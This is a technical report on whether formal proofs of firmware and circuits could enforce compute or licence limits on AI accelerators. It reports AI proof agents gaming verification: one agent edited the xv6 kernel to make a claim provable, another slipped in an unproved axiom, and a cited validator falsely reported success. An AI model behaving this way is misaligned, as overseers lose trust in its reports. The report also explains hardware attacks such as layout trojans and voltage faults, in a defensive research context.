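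This requires hardware that can isolate the unproved firmware from the controls. That is realistic, and Nvidia already uses a separation kernel in its GPU firmware.

A harder requirement is that the component's decisions stay in force after it makes them. The Isolation Engine fills in the stage-two tables, and the processor then applies them to every memory access, so the engine doesn't have to inspect each one. An accelerator would need something similar for jobs that users submit without involving the firmware. If the chip had a counter that stopped the arithmetic units after a certain number of operations, verified firmware could set the counter in advance and wouldn't need to see each job.

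Time-limited permissions raise a problem that Amazon doesn't face. If the Nitro Hypervisor never calls the Isolation Engine again, the tables stay as they are and the VMs remain isolated. But when a licence expires, something has to stop the chip. If unverified firmware decides when the verified component runs, an attacker who controls the firmware could stop that component from ever running again. To guard against this, the chip's designers could add a hardware timer that stops the arithmetic units unless the verified component renews their permission to run.

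### When the owner is the one restricted

Amazon had three advantages: a stable rule, an operator that wants to enforce it, and control over the buildings where the servers run.

The isolation rule has barely changed since Rushby's paper. To enforce it, the engine must track which VM owns each page of memory, but it doesn't have to inspect what the page contains. Firmware could likewise enforce a limit on total computation or a licence's expiry date without analysing the workload. A rule about which models may run, however, depends on the contents of memory, and officials would probably revise it often. The designers could keep the list of approved models outside the verified code, as signed data, so that revisions didn't break the proof. The proof would then show that the firmware follows the list, but it would still be hard to define what counts as the same model. This difficulty would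 arise whoever owned the chip, because it comes from the rule itself.

The restriction on access to customers' data depends on Amazon's cooperation. The Nitro System is meant to shut out AWS's own staff, and Wilson (2026), in *Overview of the AWS Nitro System*, says that no person or system has any mechanism for logging in to the servers or reading customers' memory. This restricts individual employees, including dishonest ones. But Amazon as a company writes the Isolation Engine and decides which version to install. It could write a new version without the restriction, and the proof about the old version would not prevent that. Customers therefore rely on Amazon's contracts and its commercial interest in keeping their trust. Wilson includes the contractual terms among the system's layers of enforcement.

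A company that owns a restricted accelerator has the opposite incentive, since removing the restriction lets it run what it wants. The chip would therefore need secure boot and rollback protection, with the signing keys held by someone other than the owner, and the Isolation Engine's proof covers none of these.

AWS also has physical control of its servers, which would be lost if the restricted party owned the chip. Nitro servers have a security chip that, according to Wilson, protects against unauthorised firmware and physical attacks. An attacker would also have to get into an AWS data centre and work on a server unnoticed. The owner of an accelerator, however, can take it to a laboratory, disturb its voltage thousands of times and try again on another chip if the first breaks.

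Even Amazon's chips may not all stay in its own buildings. *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, December 2026) reported that the company had begun selling chips from Annapurna, its chip-design business.

The analogy works much better when the restricted party rents accelerators, because the cloud company then controls the firmware and the building, and the customer can only submit jobs. Such rentals could cover a lot of hardware. Haranas (2026), in *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote*, quotes the head of AWS as saying that AWS has the world's largest fleet of Nvidia GPUs and plans to add two million more over two years. For those chips, a verified component could help a willing cloud company enforce a rule on its customers, but it wouldn't stop the company from breaking the rule itself.

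## The xv6 kernel, verified with AI agents

In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) at MIT had AI agents write the proof for an existing kernel, xv6, whereas the seL4 and Amazon teams wrote new code with a proof in mind. The kernel is a small Unix-like system for teaching. It has 6,657 lines of C and assembly, somewhat fewer than seL4, but it runs on eight processor cores at once, stores files and drives a disk. The project took 102 days from idea to finished theorem. The researchers spent less than $3,000 on subscriptions to Anthropic's Claude, plus the cost of some cloud machines.

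If those figures carry over to accelerator firmware, the cost of labour is no longer the main obstacle to verifying it. Whether they carry over depends on what the theorem covers and how much of the work the researchers had to do themselves.

### A model of the whole computer

The xv6 proof is about the 8,725 machine instructions the compiler produces, so it needs an exact description of what each instruction does. RISC-V International, which maintains the instruction set, publishes one in the Sail language. The description breaks every instruction into smaller steps, such as fetching it from memory, translating addresses and checking for interrupts.

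The Sail definition describes a single core. Kaashoek and Zeldovich added memory shared by the cores, two serial ports, an interrupt controller, and a disk controller that uses direct memory access (DMA). In their model, the power can also fail between any two steps, and the machine then restarts with whatever had reached the disk. The parts run concurrently, and the theorem must hold for every possible order of their steps.

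To see why the order matters, suppose two cores run the toy meter with a budget of 100, and `used` is 90. Both cores read 90, each approves a job of 10 units, and both write 100. The chip has now done 110 units of work, even though each core followed the code.

The researchers handle this with concurrent separation logic, in which a proof about some code must own each memory location the code touches. Ownership, written a ↦ v, means location a holds v and nothing else can read or write it for now. Ownership can't be duplicated, so the two cores can't both own `used`, and the proof of the faulty meter fails. The usual repair is a lock. While the lock is free, it owns `used`. A core that takes the lock owns `used` until it releases the lock, so the proof can go through the meter line by line as if the other core didn't exist.

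Devices follow the same rule. When xv6 wants to read from the disk, its driver gives the disk controller ownership of a region of memory and gets it back when the transfer finishes. As far as Kaashoek and Zeldovich know, no earlier machine-checked kernel proof included a device that uses DMA while the processor runs. Neither the seL4 proof nor the Amazon proof covers this case.

The method suits an accelerator because a proof about the meter couldn't be finished until someone showed that the copy engines can't overwrite `used`. But this works only if the model describes the copy engines correctly.

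Proving things about machine code also takes the compiler out of the trusted computing base, but it meant the agents had to justify whatever the compiler did. At one point xv6 divides a number by 360. Because this division never leaves a remainder, the compiler divided by 8 with a shift and then, instead of dividing by 45, multiplied by a huge constant chosen so that 45 times the constant wraps around to 1. For example, with 4-bit numbers, which wrap at 16, 5 × 13 = 65 wraps to 1. Multiplying a multiple of 5 by 13 therefore divides it by 5, so 15 × 13 = 195 wraps to 3. A human would find it very tedious to prove hundreds of such details.

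### What the theorem guarantees

The main theorem limits what can appear on the console. If the user types `echo hello world`, the machine may print only `hello world` or one of a few listed error messages. The theorem also covers several other commands, combinations of them, and files that have to survive a restart. It can only be true if the kernel starts up properly, keeps programs apart, handles interrupts and reads the right bytes from the disk.

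The guarantee about the console does not hold for some inputs. For example, a user can overwrite the shell, the program that reads commands, and after that anything may appear on the console. Even then, the kernel stays intact. To prove this, the agents showed that a user program executing any instruction at any address either stays within its own memory or enters the kernel at the one permitted place. seL4's theorem also holds for malicious programs.

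Other researchers can also substitute a different property of the machine's visible events in the kernel theorem. On an accelerator, those events might be jobs starting on the arithmetic units, and the property might be that the jobs' total computation stays within the budget.

The proof assistant Rocq checks the proof, so reviewers don't have to read it, but they do have to read the definitions that give the theorem its meaning. These come to 4,627 lines from the project and about 21,000 lines of the Sail definition. The whole development has about 1.6 million lines. Tools generated roughly 330,000 of them, and the agents wrote the rest.

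The theorem does not cover liveness, the property that something eventually happens. It limits what the machine may do without requiring it to do anything, so a kernel that froze at start-up would satisfy it. This is harmless for the meter, because a frozen meter approves no jobs. It would be a serious gap if the firmware had to stop the chip when a licence expired, which is another reason to use a hardware timer for that.

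The xv6 theorem also does not cover information leaks, so the proof could not show that a program never learns a secret such as an attestation key. seL4's confidentiality theorem covers some of these leaks.

The theorem also assumes that memory contains exactly the bytes of the compiled kernel at every power-on. On an accelerator, secure boot would have to ensure this. Because the theorem is about particular bytes, an inspector could check that the chip had loaded the firmware the proof covers by comparing the fingerprint of those bytes with the one in the chip's attestation report.

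### Bugs in the kernel and in the hardware definition

The work found 11 bugs in xv6, 10 in the kernel and one in the text-search program `grep`. Most were in code that students and teachers had used for years.

One bug was an overflow like the toy meter's. xv6 counts how many names each file has, but didn't check whether the count had reached its maximum. A user could give a file enough names to make the count wrap around to a negative number, and deleting one of them then crashed the kernel.

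Two others had escaped notice because people tested xv6 only on QEMU, a program that imitates a RISC-V computer.

- RISC-V lets a core keep old copies of instructions after the memory behind them changes. xv6 didn't clear these copies before starting a new program, so a core could execute leftover instructions from an earlier program. QEMU never does this, but a real RISC-V board that the researchers tested does keep running old instructions until software tells it to refresh them.
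- The kernel relied on a hardware feature that the RISC-V specification leaves off at start-up. QEMU turns it on. On a chip that followed the specification, xv6 would have received traps (forced jumps into the kernel) that it had no code to handle.

The proof also exposed an error in the official Sail definition. The page table controls what memory a program can reach, and RISC-V hardware can also record in it whether the program has used each page. In the Sail definition, a core did this by writing back the whole table entry without checking that the entry was still valid. Suppose the kernel, running on core A, deletes an entry to take a page away from a program. If core B read the entry just before the deletion, it then writes the old entry back, and the program can reach the page again. The researchers noticed the error because they couldn't prove that the page table stays correct. They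 submitted a fix, and the developers of the definition agreed the problem was real.

This error was in the mathematical description and doesn't show that any chip behaved this way. If an accelerator had a similar flaw, a program could regain access to the register that starts the arithmetic units after the firmware had revoked that access.

Attempting a proof is a good way to find errors that make the modelled hardware behave worse than the theorem needs. But if the model leaves out something harmful that the real chip does, the proof still succeeds and doesn't reveal the omission.

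Kaashoek and Zeldovich therefore also tested the model. They ran 77 small programs on QEMU, on the RISC-V board and on a simulation of an open-source processor, leaving out tests of devices that a platform lacked. They tried to prove that the model could produce every result they saw, and found 35 discrepancies. The most worrying involved the disk. The model assumed that the disk finished requests in the order it received them, but QEMU's disk sometimes didn't, so the proof about the driver had not covered what the device actually did. The researchers corrected the model and the agents repaired the proof.

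A chip can comply fully with the RISC-V specification and still fall outside the theorem. The Sail definition gives every chip the same small cache of recent address translations, with fixed rules for what it discards, and in the tests, QEMU kept an entry that the model discards. RISC-V also lets chips reorder memory operations more freely than the model does. The board in the tests lacks some features that xv6 uses, so the theorem doesn't apply to it as it stands. Voltage attacks are out of scope because, although the power can fail at any moment in the model, a core with power always follows the ISA.

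### What the researchers still had to do

The two researchers typed 6,058 prompts, about 160,000 words in all. Most were short, like "finish this proof". In the long ones, they told an agent which abstraction to use or rejected one it had proposed.

The agents' main weakness was choosing abstractions. They first described every file-system function in terms of the raw bytes on the disk, and the descriptions became so long and fragile that the agents could not finish. The researchers made them describe files and directories instead, and the proofs then succeeded. On several other tasks, an agent spent days adding lemmas without getting closer to the goal. The researchers threw that work away and started again with a more precise request, and in three cases they needed three attempts. The researchers also had to work out which code should own which memory, but once they had, the agents were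 good at the proofs.

The agents sometimes tried to get around a difficult proof. One agent couldn't prove a claim because the kernel had a bug, so it changed the xv6 source code to make the claim provable. The researchers caught this because the agent had no permission to change the official copy of xv6. Another time, an agent added an axiom, a statement that Rocq accepts without proof, which the researchers found in an automatic report of every axiom the theorem relied on.

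The researchers found a subtler failure near the end, when they asked an agent to confirm that every part of the project was complete. The agent replied that the theorem about surviving crashes was vacuous. The theorem assumed that each restart began with a brand-new disk, so it proved nothing about the data on the old one. A design document had recorded this, but the researchers hadn't read it in full.

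The toy meter has the same kind of hole. Its first line sets `used` to zero, so an owner could get a fresh budget by restarting the chip. The proof is valid, but the specification covers only one session.

*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) reports similar problems from a project in which agents, mostly Claude Opus 5.5, wrote 44,653 lines of Isabelle. In one case, an agent's validator reported complete success even though its rules accepted a bogus proof. In another, an agent's script for comparing files compared none because it had the wrong file names. The agent noticed that mistake itself, but the more serious errors were found only through independent review and testing. The people who approve the specification for an execution restriction should therefore not rely on the agents' own account of it.

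Human engineers did much the same work when Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026) applied AI provers to cryptographic code in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*. The engineers designed the specifications, found the loop invariants and chose the abstractions. The paper's evidence is thin, since it rests on two theorems and some informal experiments. On xv6 the agents did more, including drafting many of the intermediate specifications, but the researchers still had to correct the important ones.

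### Comparing the effort with seL4's

If both researchers worked on nothing else, 102 days comes to just over half a person-year. The first seL4 proof and its tools took about 20 person-years, roughly 35 times as much. That ratio is not a clean measure of what AI contributed, because the seL4 team had to invent much of its method, while Kaashoek and Zeldovich could start from the Sail definition and from Iris, an existing separation logic. Both had years of experience with verified file systems, and Kaashoek co-wrote xv6. The two teams also proved different things.

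| | seL4 | xv6 |
|---|---|---|
| Main result | Each kernel operation matches an abstract specification | The kernel keeps its invariants, and certain commands print only permitted output |
| Confidentiality | Proved on three of four architectures | Not covered |
| Several cores sharing one kernel | Not covered | Covered |
| Boot code and assembly | Assumed correct | Covered |
| Devices using DMA | Assumed absent or harmless | Covered for a model of one disk controller |

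Neither proof covers everything the other does. The seL4 proofs establish more about who may do what, including an integrity theorem, while the xv6 proof removes many of the assumptions that would worry someone whose opponent owns the chip. Even so, these differences can't explain most of the 35-fold gap, and the researchers think nobody would have done a proof at this level of detail by hand.

Evidence from seL4 itself is more mixed. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that proved 77.6% of the theorems in a seL4 benchmark. A small language model, trained on other seL4 proofs, suggests next steps, and Isabelle tries each of them. The system repairs some of the steps that fail, discards any proof state for which it finds a counterexample, and continues from the most promising states that remain. If it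 runs out of attempts, it calls Sledgehammer, a conventional automated prover that proved 40.3% of the theorems on its own.

The headline figure overstates the system's ability, because many seL4 theorems have very short proofs. The theorems it proved account for only 36.2% of the lines of proof in the benchmark, and it proved about 20% of the theorems whose human proofs are longer than ten lines. It was also given every theorem after people had decided what to prove and in what order. The xv6 agents used far more capable models and had to find most of the intermediate steps themselves, so their results are a better guide to what is now possible.

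### What now limits a proof about firmware

For firmware about the size of xv6, on a processor with a published definition, the proof looks like months of work for a small expert team. A chip company could easily afford that. Maintenance looks manageable too. The researchers updated the proof 26 times for new versions of xv6, and the typical update took 35 minutes of agent time and two prompts. The slowest they could measure took 12.2 hours, after a change that added a check to the code. Most of these updates were small, so they are not comparable to the redesign that took the seL4 team a person-year. Changing a specification was still slow, because many other proofs depended on it.

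If the square law that Heiser cites still held, firmware with a specification ten times the size would take a hundred times the effort to verify. At the prices Kaashoek and Zeldovich paid, the subscriptions would cost about $300,000, which is little for a chip company. But if the researchers' own time grew at the same rate, the project would also need more than 50 person-years from people with rare skills. Nobody knows whether the law applies to agents, so for now it is still sensible to put the restriction in a small component.

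The hardware model is harder to obtain. A model of a RISC-V control processor could start from the Sail definition, but that definition doesn't cover copy engines, doorbells or the registers that start the arithmetic units. Kaashoek and Zeldovich wrote their own device models, about 1,800 lines of which bear on the theorem, and still got details wrong, even though the devices were simple and publicly documented. Nvidia leaves much of the equivalent hardware undocumented, so outsiders would have to guess how it behaves. The manufacturer could write the model, but a government relying on the proof would then need to test that model against real chips, as Kaashoek and Zeldovich did with their board.

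## Proofs about the circuit: a signing device and an open AI accelerator

The xv6 proof assumes that the processor executes each instruction as the ISA defines it. That depends on the processor's circuit, which engineers describe in a language such as Verilog. A Verilog description lists the chip's registers and memories and gives the logic that computes their next values at each tick of the clock. It is as precise as a program, so people can prove theorems about it too. If they prove that the described circuit follows the ISA, they only have to assume that the manufactured chip matches the description.

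Researchers have done this for small security devices. For AI accelerators, the work is at a much earlier stage.

### Knox and Parfait

A hardware security module (HSM) is a small device that holds a secret and does one job with it. Certificate authorities keep their signing keys in HSMs, so that an intruder who takes over the server can request signatures but can't copy the key. *Verifying Hardware Security Modules with Information-Preserving Refinement* (Athalye, Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2022) presented Knox, a framework for proving such a device correct from its specification down to its wires. *Modular Verification of Secure and Leakage-Free Systems* (Athalye, Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues, 2024) presented Knox's successor, Parfait. The table gives the sizes in lines, excluding the definitions of standard cryptographic algorithms.

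| Device | Framework | Specification | Software | Verilog | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup of a secret, protected by a PIN | Knox | 32 | 190 | 2,670 | 470 |
| Password hasher | Knox | 5 | 240 | 3,020 | 650 |
| Generator of login codes | Knox | 10 | 360 | 2,950 | 830 |
| Certificate signer | Parfait | 40 | 2,300 | 13,500 | 810 |
| Password hasher | Parfait | 30 | 1,000 | 13,500 | 510 |

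The Parfait devices in the table use Ibex, an open-source RISC-V processor whose designers did not have proofs in mind. The researchers also verified both devices on a smaller processor, making four verified designs in all.

These proofs are short. Parfait's signer needed about one line of proof for every 20 lines of software and Verilog, while the first seL4 proof needed more than 23 lines for each line of C. Parfait's proofs are shorter partly because it reuses a cryptographic library that comes with its own proofs and leaves most of the reasoning about the circuit to an automatic solver. The solver took 80 hours for the signer and six minutes for the password hasher. The paper doesn't give the human effort for the first device, because the team built the framework at the same time. Adding the second application and moving to the second processor took two hours each.

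### Leaks through timing

Both frameworks prove a property called information-preserving refinement. It is ordinary refinement plus a limit on what an attacker can learn by setting the input wires and reading the output wires on every clock cycle.

To prove it, the researchers write an emulator, a program that imitates the signals on the device's wires without access to its secrets. The emulator can only send requests to the specification and receive the answers. The theorem is that, for every sequence of inputs, the emulator produces exactly the same outputs as the circuit, at the same ticks. Because the emulator does this without the secrets, the wires can't reveal anything about them beyond what the specification's answers reveal.

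Suppose a device compares a four-digit PIN with a guess, one digit at a time, and stops at the first wrong digit. It takes longer to answer when more of the leading digits are right, so an attacker can find the digits one by one in at most 40 guesses, instead of up to 10,000. The timing depends on the true PIN, but the specification reveals only whether a guess is right, so no emulator can imitate the device and the proof fails.

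Knox also caught a more surprising bug. The PIN device allows ten wrong guesses and keeps the count in memory that survives a loss of power. It adds one after a wrong guess and resets the count to zero after a correct one. In an early version, the compiled code took slightly longer to save the count after a wrong guess than after a correct one. An attacker who cut the power between those two moments could keep guessing without limit, because the device never saved the higher count after a wrong guess but still reset it after a correct one. The bug existed even though each piece of code did what its programmer intended and the device recovered properly from power cuts.

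An owner who controls a chip's power supply would look for this kind of bug in a compute meter. To keep its count across restarts, a meter would have to save the count before each job starts, and a proof would have to cover a power cut at every clock tick, as Knox's proof does.

Knox analyzes a whole device at once, treating inputs and secrets as algebraic unknowns. This fails for public-key signatures because each one takes tens of millions of clock cycles, and the formulas become too complicated for the solver. Parfait instead divides the proof into five levels: the specification, a program in a language suited to proofs, C code, assembly code and the circuit. If each level reveals no more than the one above it, the circuit reveals no more than the specification. For the last step, Parfait runs the assembly code and the circuit side by side. Whenever the solver proves that a register holds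 the same value in both, Parfait replaces the long formula for that value with a new symbol to keep later formulas manageable.

The things the result still takes on trust include the specification, the description of how a well-behaved computer communicates with the device, two compilers and the solver. As with Amazon's proof, no single checker covers the whole argument, and written reasoning connects the parts. The researchers also made two small changes to Ibex, including replacing its multiplier with a simpler description. The method cannot yet handle processors that execute instructions out of order, as many fast ones do.

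### A licence checker is about this size

Suppose an authority signs licences, each with a serial number and an amount of computation. The chip keeps the last serial number and the remaining amount in permanent memory.

```
on receiving (serial, amount, signature):
    if signature is valid and serial > last_serial:
        last_serial = serial
        remaining = amount
        reply "accepted"
    else:
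        reply "refused"
```

The test on `serial` stops the owner from using a licence twice. (A real licence would also have to name the chip, or the owner could load the same one onto a thousand chips.)

Much like the licence checker, Parfait's signer reads a message, loads its saved state, does some public-key arithmetic, saves the new state and replies. Checking a signature takes the same kind of arithmetic as making one. Knox's login-code device already makes a comparison similar to the licence checker's comparison of serial numbers, because it refuses any time earlier than the last one it received. A proof about the licence checker would therefore probably be about as hard as the one about the signer. The security blocks that the researcher James Petrie has proposed for checking licences inside the chip are a natural target for such a proof.

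Parfait also avoids a weakness of the seL4 and xv6 proofs. The device's firmware is in read-only memory, and the theorem covers it together with the circuit, so the owner can't load older or different firmware. But the manufacturer also can't fix a mistake in the specification after the chip leaves the factory.

Speed shouldn't be a problem, because a chip might check a licence only once a day. The verified signer produces 1.1 signatures a second, compared with 12 to 14 for two commercial HSMs, mainly because its verified compiler generates slow code. The difference would matter on a busy server. If the chip had to send the authority a random number to prove that a licence was fresh, it would need a random number generator, which Knox's definition doesn't allow. Zhao (2024) extended the definition to cover such generators.

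A signing device only has to answer messages, but a licence checker also has to control whether the arithmetic units run. A theorem about the checker's own wires does not cover what the rest of the accelerator does with them.

### NVDLA's configuration port

Nvidia has published the Verilog for NVDLA (Nvidia Deep Learning Accelerator), which is meant mainly for small, low-power devices. The large configuration in *Flexible Vector Integration in Embedded RISC-V SoCs* (2025) has 2,048 units that multiply and add.

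A nearby processor assigns work to NVDLA by writing to the accelerator's configuration registers. *Bare-Metal RISC-V + NVDLA SoC for Efficient Deep Learning Inference* (2025) shows that ordinary load and store instructions are enough to do this. The writes arrive through one port, and the block behind that port controls all three main processing blocks, according to *Integrating NVIDIA Deep Learning Accelerator (NVDLA) with RISC-V SoC on FireSim* (2019). Weights and inputs come from memory by a separate route.

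This makes the port a promising place for a restriction. A check there could stop a job from starting, but it couldn't identify which model the job used. A check in a GPU's fetch engine has the same limitation.

In *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification*, Hasan, Hasan and colleagues (2026) examined whether the module that receives these requests stops requesters without the right privilege from reaching the registers. Language-model agents listed what needed protecting, matched it against a public catalogue of hardware weaknesses, planned the tests and wrote the test code. The researchers then ran the tests in a simulator.

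The module has no such check. A request consists of a 16-bit address, a 32-bit value and two one-bit flags, none of which identifies the sender. One line of the Verilog fixes the module's "ready" signal at 1, so the module accepts every request. In the simulation, it passed 30 of the 31 test requests on to other parts of NVDLA. The remaining request had an address that belongs to no component.

A chip's designers may block untrusted requests before they reach the port, so Hasan and colleagues don't claim that products containing NVDLA are vulnerable. But a designer who wanted to restrict the owner couldn't rely on the unmodified module. The paper's suggested remedies include adding the sender's identity to each request and keeping "ready" at 0 until a check succeeds.

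Simulation was enough here because a single forwarded request disproves the rule. Showing that a repaired module follows the rule would take a proof about every possible sequence of requests, and even that proof would cover only a small part of NVDLA. The study didn't examine the arithmetic units, buffers or memory interface, or look for ways to start a job without using the port.

### From a signing device to a GPU

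Ibex's logic has very roughly 100,000 transistors, while Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion. The solver took 80 hours to cover less than a second of the signer's running time, so nobody is likely to verify a whole GPU this way. *Security Verification of Microelectronic Systems with Integrated AI Accelerators* (Islam, Tabassum and colleagues, 2025) describes scale as a general limit on checking designs before manufacture.

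Size is only part of the difficulty. Parfait proves only that Ibex correctly runs the program in its read-only memory. A GPU's owner can submit any program, so the proof would have to cover all possible programs.

A restriction could still hold, however, if the GPU's arithmetic units gave wrong answers, as long as they stopped when permission ended. Suppose the designers connect a permission wire from the licence checker to each block of arithmetic units, so that a block can't produce results while its wire is at 0. They could prove this for one block and reuse the proof for its identical copies. They would then need to prove that each wire comes from the checker and that nothing else on the chip can override it. These claims about connections are much easier to prove than a claim about everything the GPU computes. The proof would still require access to the full design, which Nvidia doesn't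 publish for its data-centre GPUs.

### From the circuit description to the chip

Design software turns Verilog into a network of logic gates, and then into a layout that a factory can manufacture. A bug in that software could produce a chip that lacks a property proved about the Verilog. Engineers guard against this with equivalence checking. A tool pairs each register in the Verilog with its counterpart among the gates, then uses a solver to search for any input that would give the two different next values. If the solver proves that no such input exists for any pair, the two circuits behave identically. Another tool compares the gates with the layout.

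Design software usually adds test circuits after the Verilog is finished, so that the factory can load values directly into the chip's registers and look for defects. Engineers normally run the equivalence check with test mode switched off, so the check doesn't cover how the chip behaves in that mode. An owner who could switch it on might write to `remaining` directly. To prevent this, the proof would have to cover test mode, or the factory would have to disable it permanently.

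Someone at the factory could change the layout after receiving it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) counts untrusted suppliers among the severe security challenges for rules that rely on the chips themselves. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) used the same Ibex processor as Parfait to show how small such a change could be.

Designers build layouts from a library of standard cells that each perform a simple function. An XOR cell outputs 1 when its two inputs differ, and an XNOR cell outputs 1 when they match. In some libraries the two look the same under an electron microscope. Dorschel and colleagues swapped three cells in one layout of the Ibex processor and two in another, which made its privilege check always return "allowed". They tested this on layouts and did not manufacture the chips. An attacker could do the same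 to the comparison of serial numbers in a licence checker, and every proof about its Verilog would still be valid. One person with access to the files at the factory might be able to make the change.

The remedy, avoiding nine easily confused cell types in the 28-nanometre library, increased the chip's area by only 0.013%. An attacker could still insert one of those cells, but it would look different from the cell the layout called for. The remedy works only against swaps of standard cells. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* describes an exercise with 7-nanometre technology in which 23 designers hardened layouts against three attackers. Even the best layouts kept some exploitable weaknesses.

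### Imaging and sampling

Inspectors can compare a finished chip with its layout by removing silicon from the back and photographing the cells, which destroys the chip. Puschner, Moos and colleagues (2023), in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, tried this on four chips and found 37 of 40 planted changes among 3.4 million cells. All three misses were on the 28-nanometre chip, which had the smallest features. Dorschel and colleagues later found all 40 with a better method of comparing images, but it can't distinguish different cells that look the same. They expect such cells to become more common as features shrink, and leading AI chips have much smaller features than the chips tested.

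Imaging slightly less than a square millimetre of the 28-nanometre chip took 36 hours. At that rate, one microscope would need about three and a half years to image an H100, which measures about 800 square millimetres. Inspectors could save most of that time by imaging only the licence checker and its wires, if they had another way to rule out a bypass elsewhere on the chip.

Because the method destroys chips, inspectors can examine only a sample. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that inspectors check the design and then confirm that a few randomly chosen chips match it. But *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022) argues that a few clean chips don't show that a whole batch is clean.

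Which of them is right depends on how many altered chips the attacker needs. If a fraction f of the chips are altered, the chance that n random samples miss all of them is about (1 − f)ⁿ. A spy who needs only one altered chip will almost certainly escape detection, but someone who wants to train a large model in breach of a rule needs thousands. If 10,000 chips out of 100,000 are altered, 30 samples miss them all only about 4% of the time. If 1,000 are altered, inspectors need about 300 samples for similar confidence. So sampling suits limits on large-scale training quite well, provided the inspectors can recognise an altered chip and can sample from every chip, including any the owner has hidden.

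The inspectors must also choose the samples themselves. A forum post on trusted hardware, *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, points out that a buyer's own tests won't convince anyone else, because the buyer and the manufacturer may be working together.

Infrared inspection leaves the chip intact and in place, so it could cover many more chips than microscope inspection. Huang (2023), in *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*, describes photographing chips through their backs with a modified digital camera, which works because silicon is transparent to infrared light. Combined with tests that the chip runs on itself, this can rule out sizeable extra circuits. The resolution is too low to show that someone has swapped one cell for another, so it would complement the microscope but couldn't replace it.

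### From ones and zeros to voltages

Even a chip that matches its layout perfectly can violate the proof's assumptions. In the Verilog model, every wire is at 0 or 1, and every signal arrives before the next clock tick. On the real chip, this is true only within certain limits of voltage, temperature and clock speed. Voltage fault injection pushes the chip outside those limits. When the supply voltage drops for an instant, the gates slow down, and a register, such as the one that holds the result of the licence check, may store an old value because the new one hasn't arrived.

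Knox and Parfait exclude these attacks. They assume an attacker who controls the host computer and can send the device any bits at any time, but can't, for example, apply 5 volts to a 3.3-volt input. That assumption is reasonable for an HSM in a guarded data centre, but not for an accelerator in its owner's possession.

Designers can extend the proof to cover some faults. They might compute the licence check twice in separate circuits and require both results to agree, then prove that no single wrong bit can grant permission. The theorem would not cover an attacker who can cause two faults at once. Islam and colleagues describe a tool, SoFI, that uses formal methods to find which faults would break a security property. It needs a description of the attacker's technique, so it may miss new techniques.

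With physical access, an owner can also use laboratory instruments to look for leaks in a device's power consumption or electromagnetic radiation. The Parfait theorem shows that the number of clock ticks doesn't reveal the signing key, but it doesn't cover these leaks. Like the timing leaks that seL4's proof leaves out, they threaten an attestation key but not a licence checker that holds only a public key. Some proposals therefore put the accelerator in a tamper-resistant enclosure to keep the owner's instruments away from it.

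## NVIDIA's GPU firmware

Nvidia began proving properties of its own GPU firmware in late 2018, and some of the proved code now ships in its products. The proofs are meant to keep attackers from taking over the firmware, and none of them concerns limits on what the chip may run. But firmware that enforced such limits would probably run on the same control processors and depend on the same start-up code, so Nvidia's work is a good guide to what a chip company can already do.

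Much of the public detail comes from AdaCore, which supplies the verification tools. Its undated case study, *Adoption of SPARK Ushers in a New Era in Security-Critical Software Development*, is marketing material, so its account of the benefits deserves some caution. It is more useful as a source on which code Nvidia chose to verify.

### The control processors

Besides its arithmetic units, an Nvidia GPU contains many small processors that run firmware. These used to be based on Nvidia's own Falcon design. According to RISC-V International's *How NVIDIA Shipped One Billion RISC-V Cores In 2024* (2025), the company started replacing them with RISC-V cores in 2016. Each chipset now has between 10 and 40 of these cores, and the total shipped passed one billion in 2024. The cores run more than 30 applications on the same boot code, operating system and libraries, so a proof about the shared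 code is useful for many applications.

Some cores handle a single function, such as the display, the memory controller or the links between chips. Others manage power, resources or security for the whole chip. The most important core for restricting what the chip may run is the GPU System Processor (GSP), which initialises the chip and manages its resources. The GSP receives high-level commands from the driver on the host computer and turns them into writes to the GPU's control registers. RISC-V International says it has full access to everything in the GPU, including memory. GSP firmware is therefore well placed to enforce a restriction, but a bug in it could also defeat one.

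Another core handles context switching, in which the GPU pauses one job to run another. A check there would be closer to the work itself than a check on the GSP. But a training job that has the GPU to itself for weeks might never trigger the check.

The separation kernel divides the software on a core into isolated partitions, as Amazon's Nitro Isolation Engine does with virtual machines. For example, software certified to the strictest car-safety standard can run in one partition while uncertified software runs in another. When several virtual machines share a GPU, each has its own partition on the GSP. Security Point Break's *Resilience and Secure by Design Are Replacing Patch and Pray* (2025), a news report on a talk by two Nvidia engineers, reports that each partition has its own signed configuration and that hardware enforces the boundaries.

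This arrangement is promising for a licence checker. The checker could run in its own partition, and the configuration could give only that partition access to the register that starts the arithmetic units. The owner couldn't change the configuration without a valid signature. Some governance proposals, such as flexHEG, would use a similar processor to check whether workloads follow rules.

Nvidia also has hardware to restrict direct memory access (DMA), a problem that the seL4 proof excludes by assumption and Amazon's proof doesn't yet fully cover. The Linux kernel documentation's *Falcon (FAst Logic Controller)* describes a unit called the IO-PMP that controls which memory a core's DMA engine can reach. *How to secure unique ecosystem shipping 1 billion+ cores?* (Zabrocki, 2025) lists a RISC-V version among the extensions that Nvidia created and the RISC-V community later ratified. A proof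 could rely on this unit if it included a model of the hardware and showed that the firmware always configures the unit correctly. The GPU's copy engines would need similar limits.

### From power-on to the GSP

According to the Linux kernel documentation, a separate core called the Foundation Security Processor (FSP) starts the boot chain on Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, including the H100.

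1. The FSP starts as soon as the GPU has power, from code in read-only memory, and completes its own secure boot without help from the host.
2. The driver on the host sends the FSP a message with the memory address of the next piece of firmware, known as the FMC, along with a cryptographic fingerprint, a public key and a signature.
3. The FSP checks the signature and starts the FMC.
4. The FMC checks and starts GSP-RM, the resource manager that then runs on the GSP.

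In the previous generation, Ampere, the driver had to extract code from the graphics card's BIOS and coordinate several stages on two different processors. The newer chain is easier to reason about because the driver only delivers a message.

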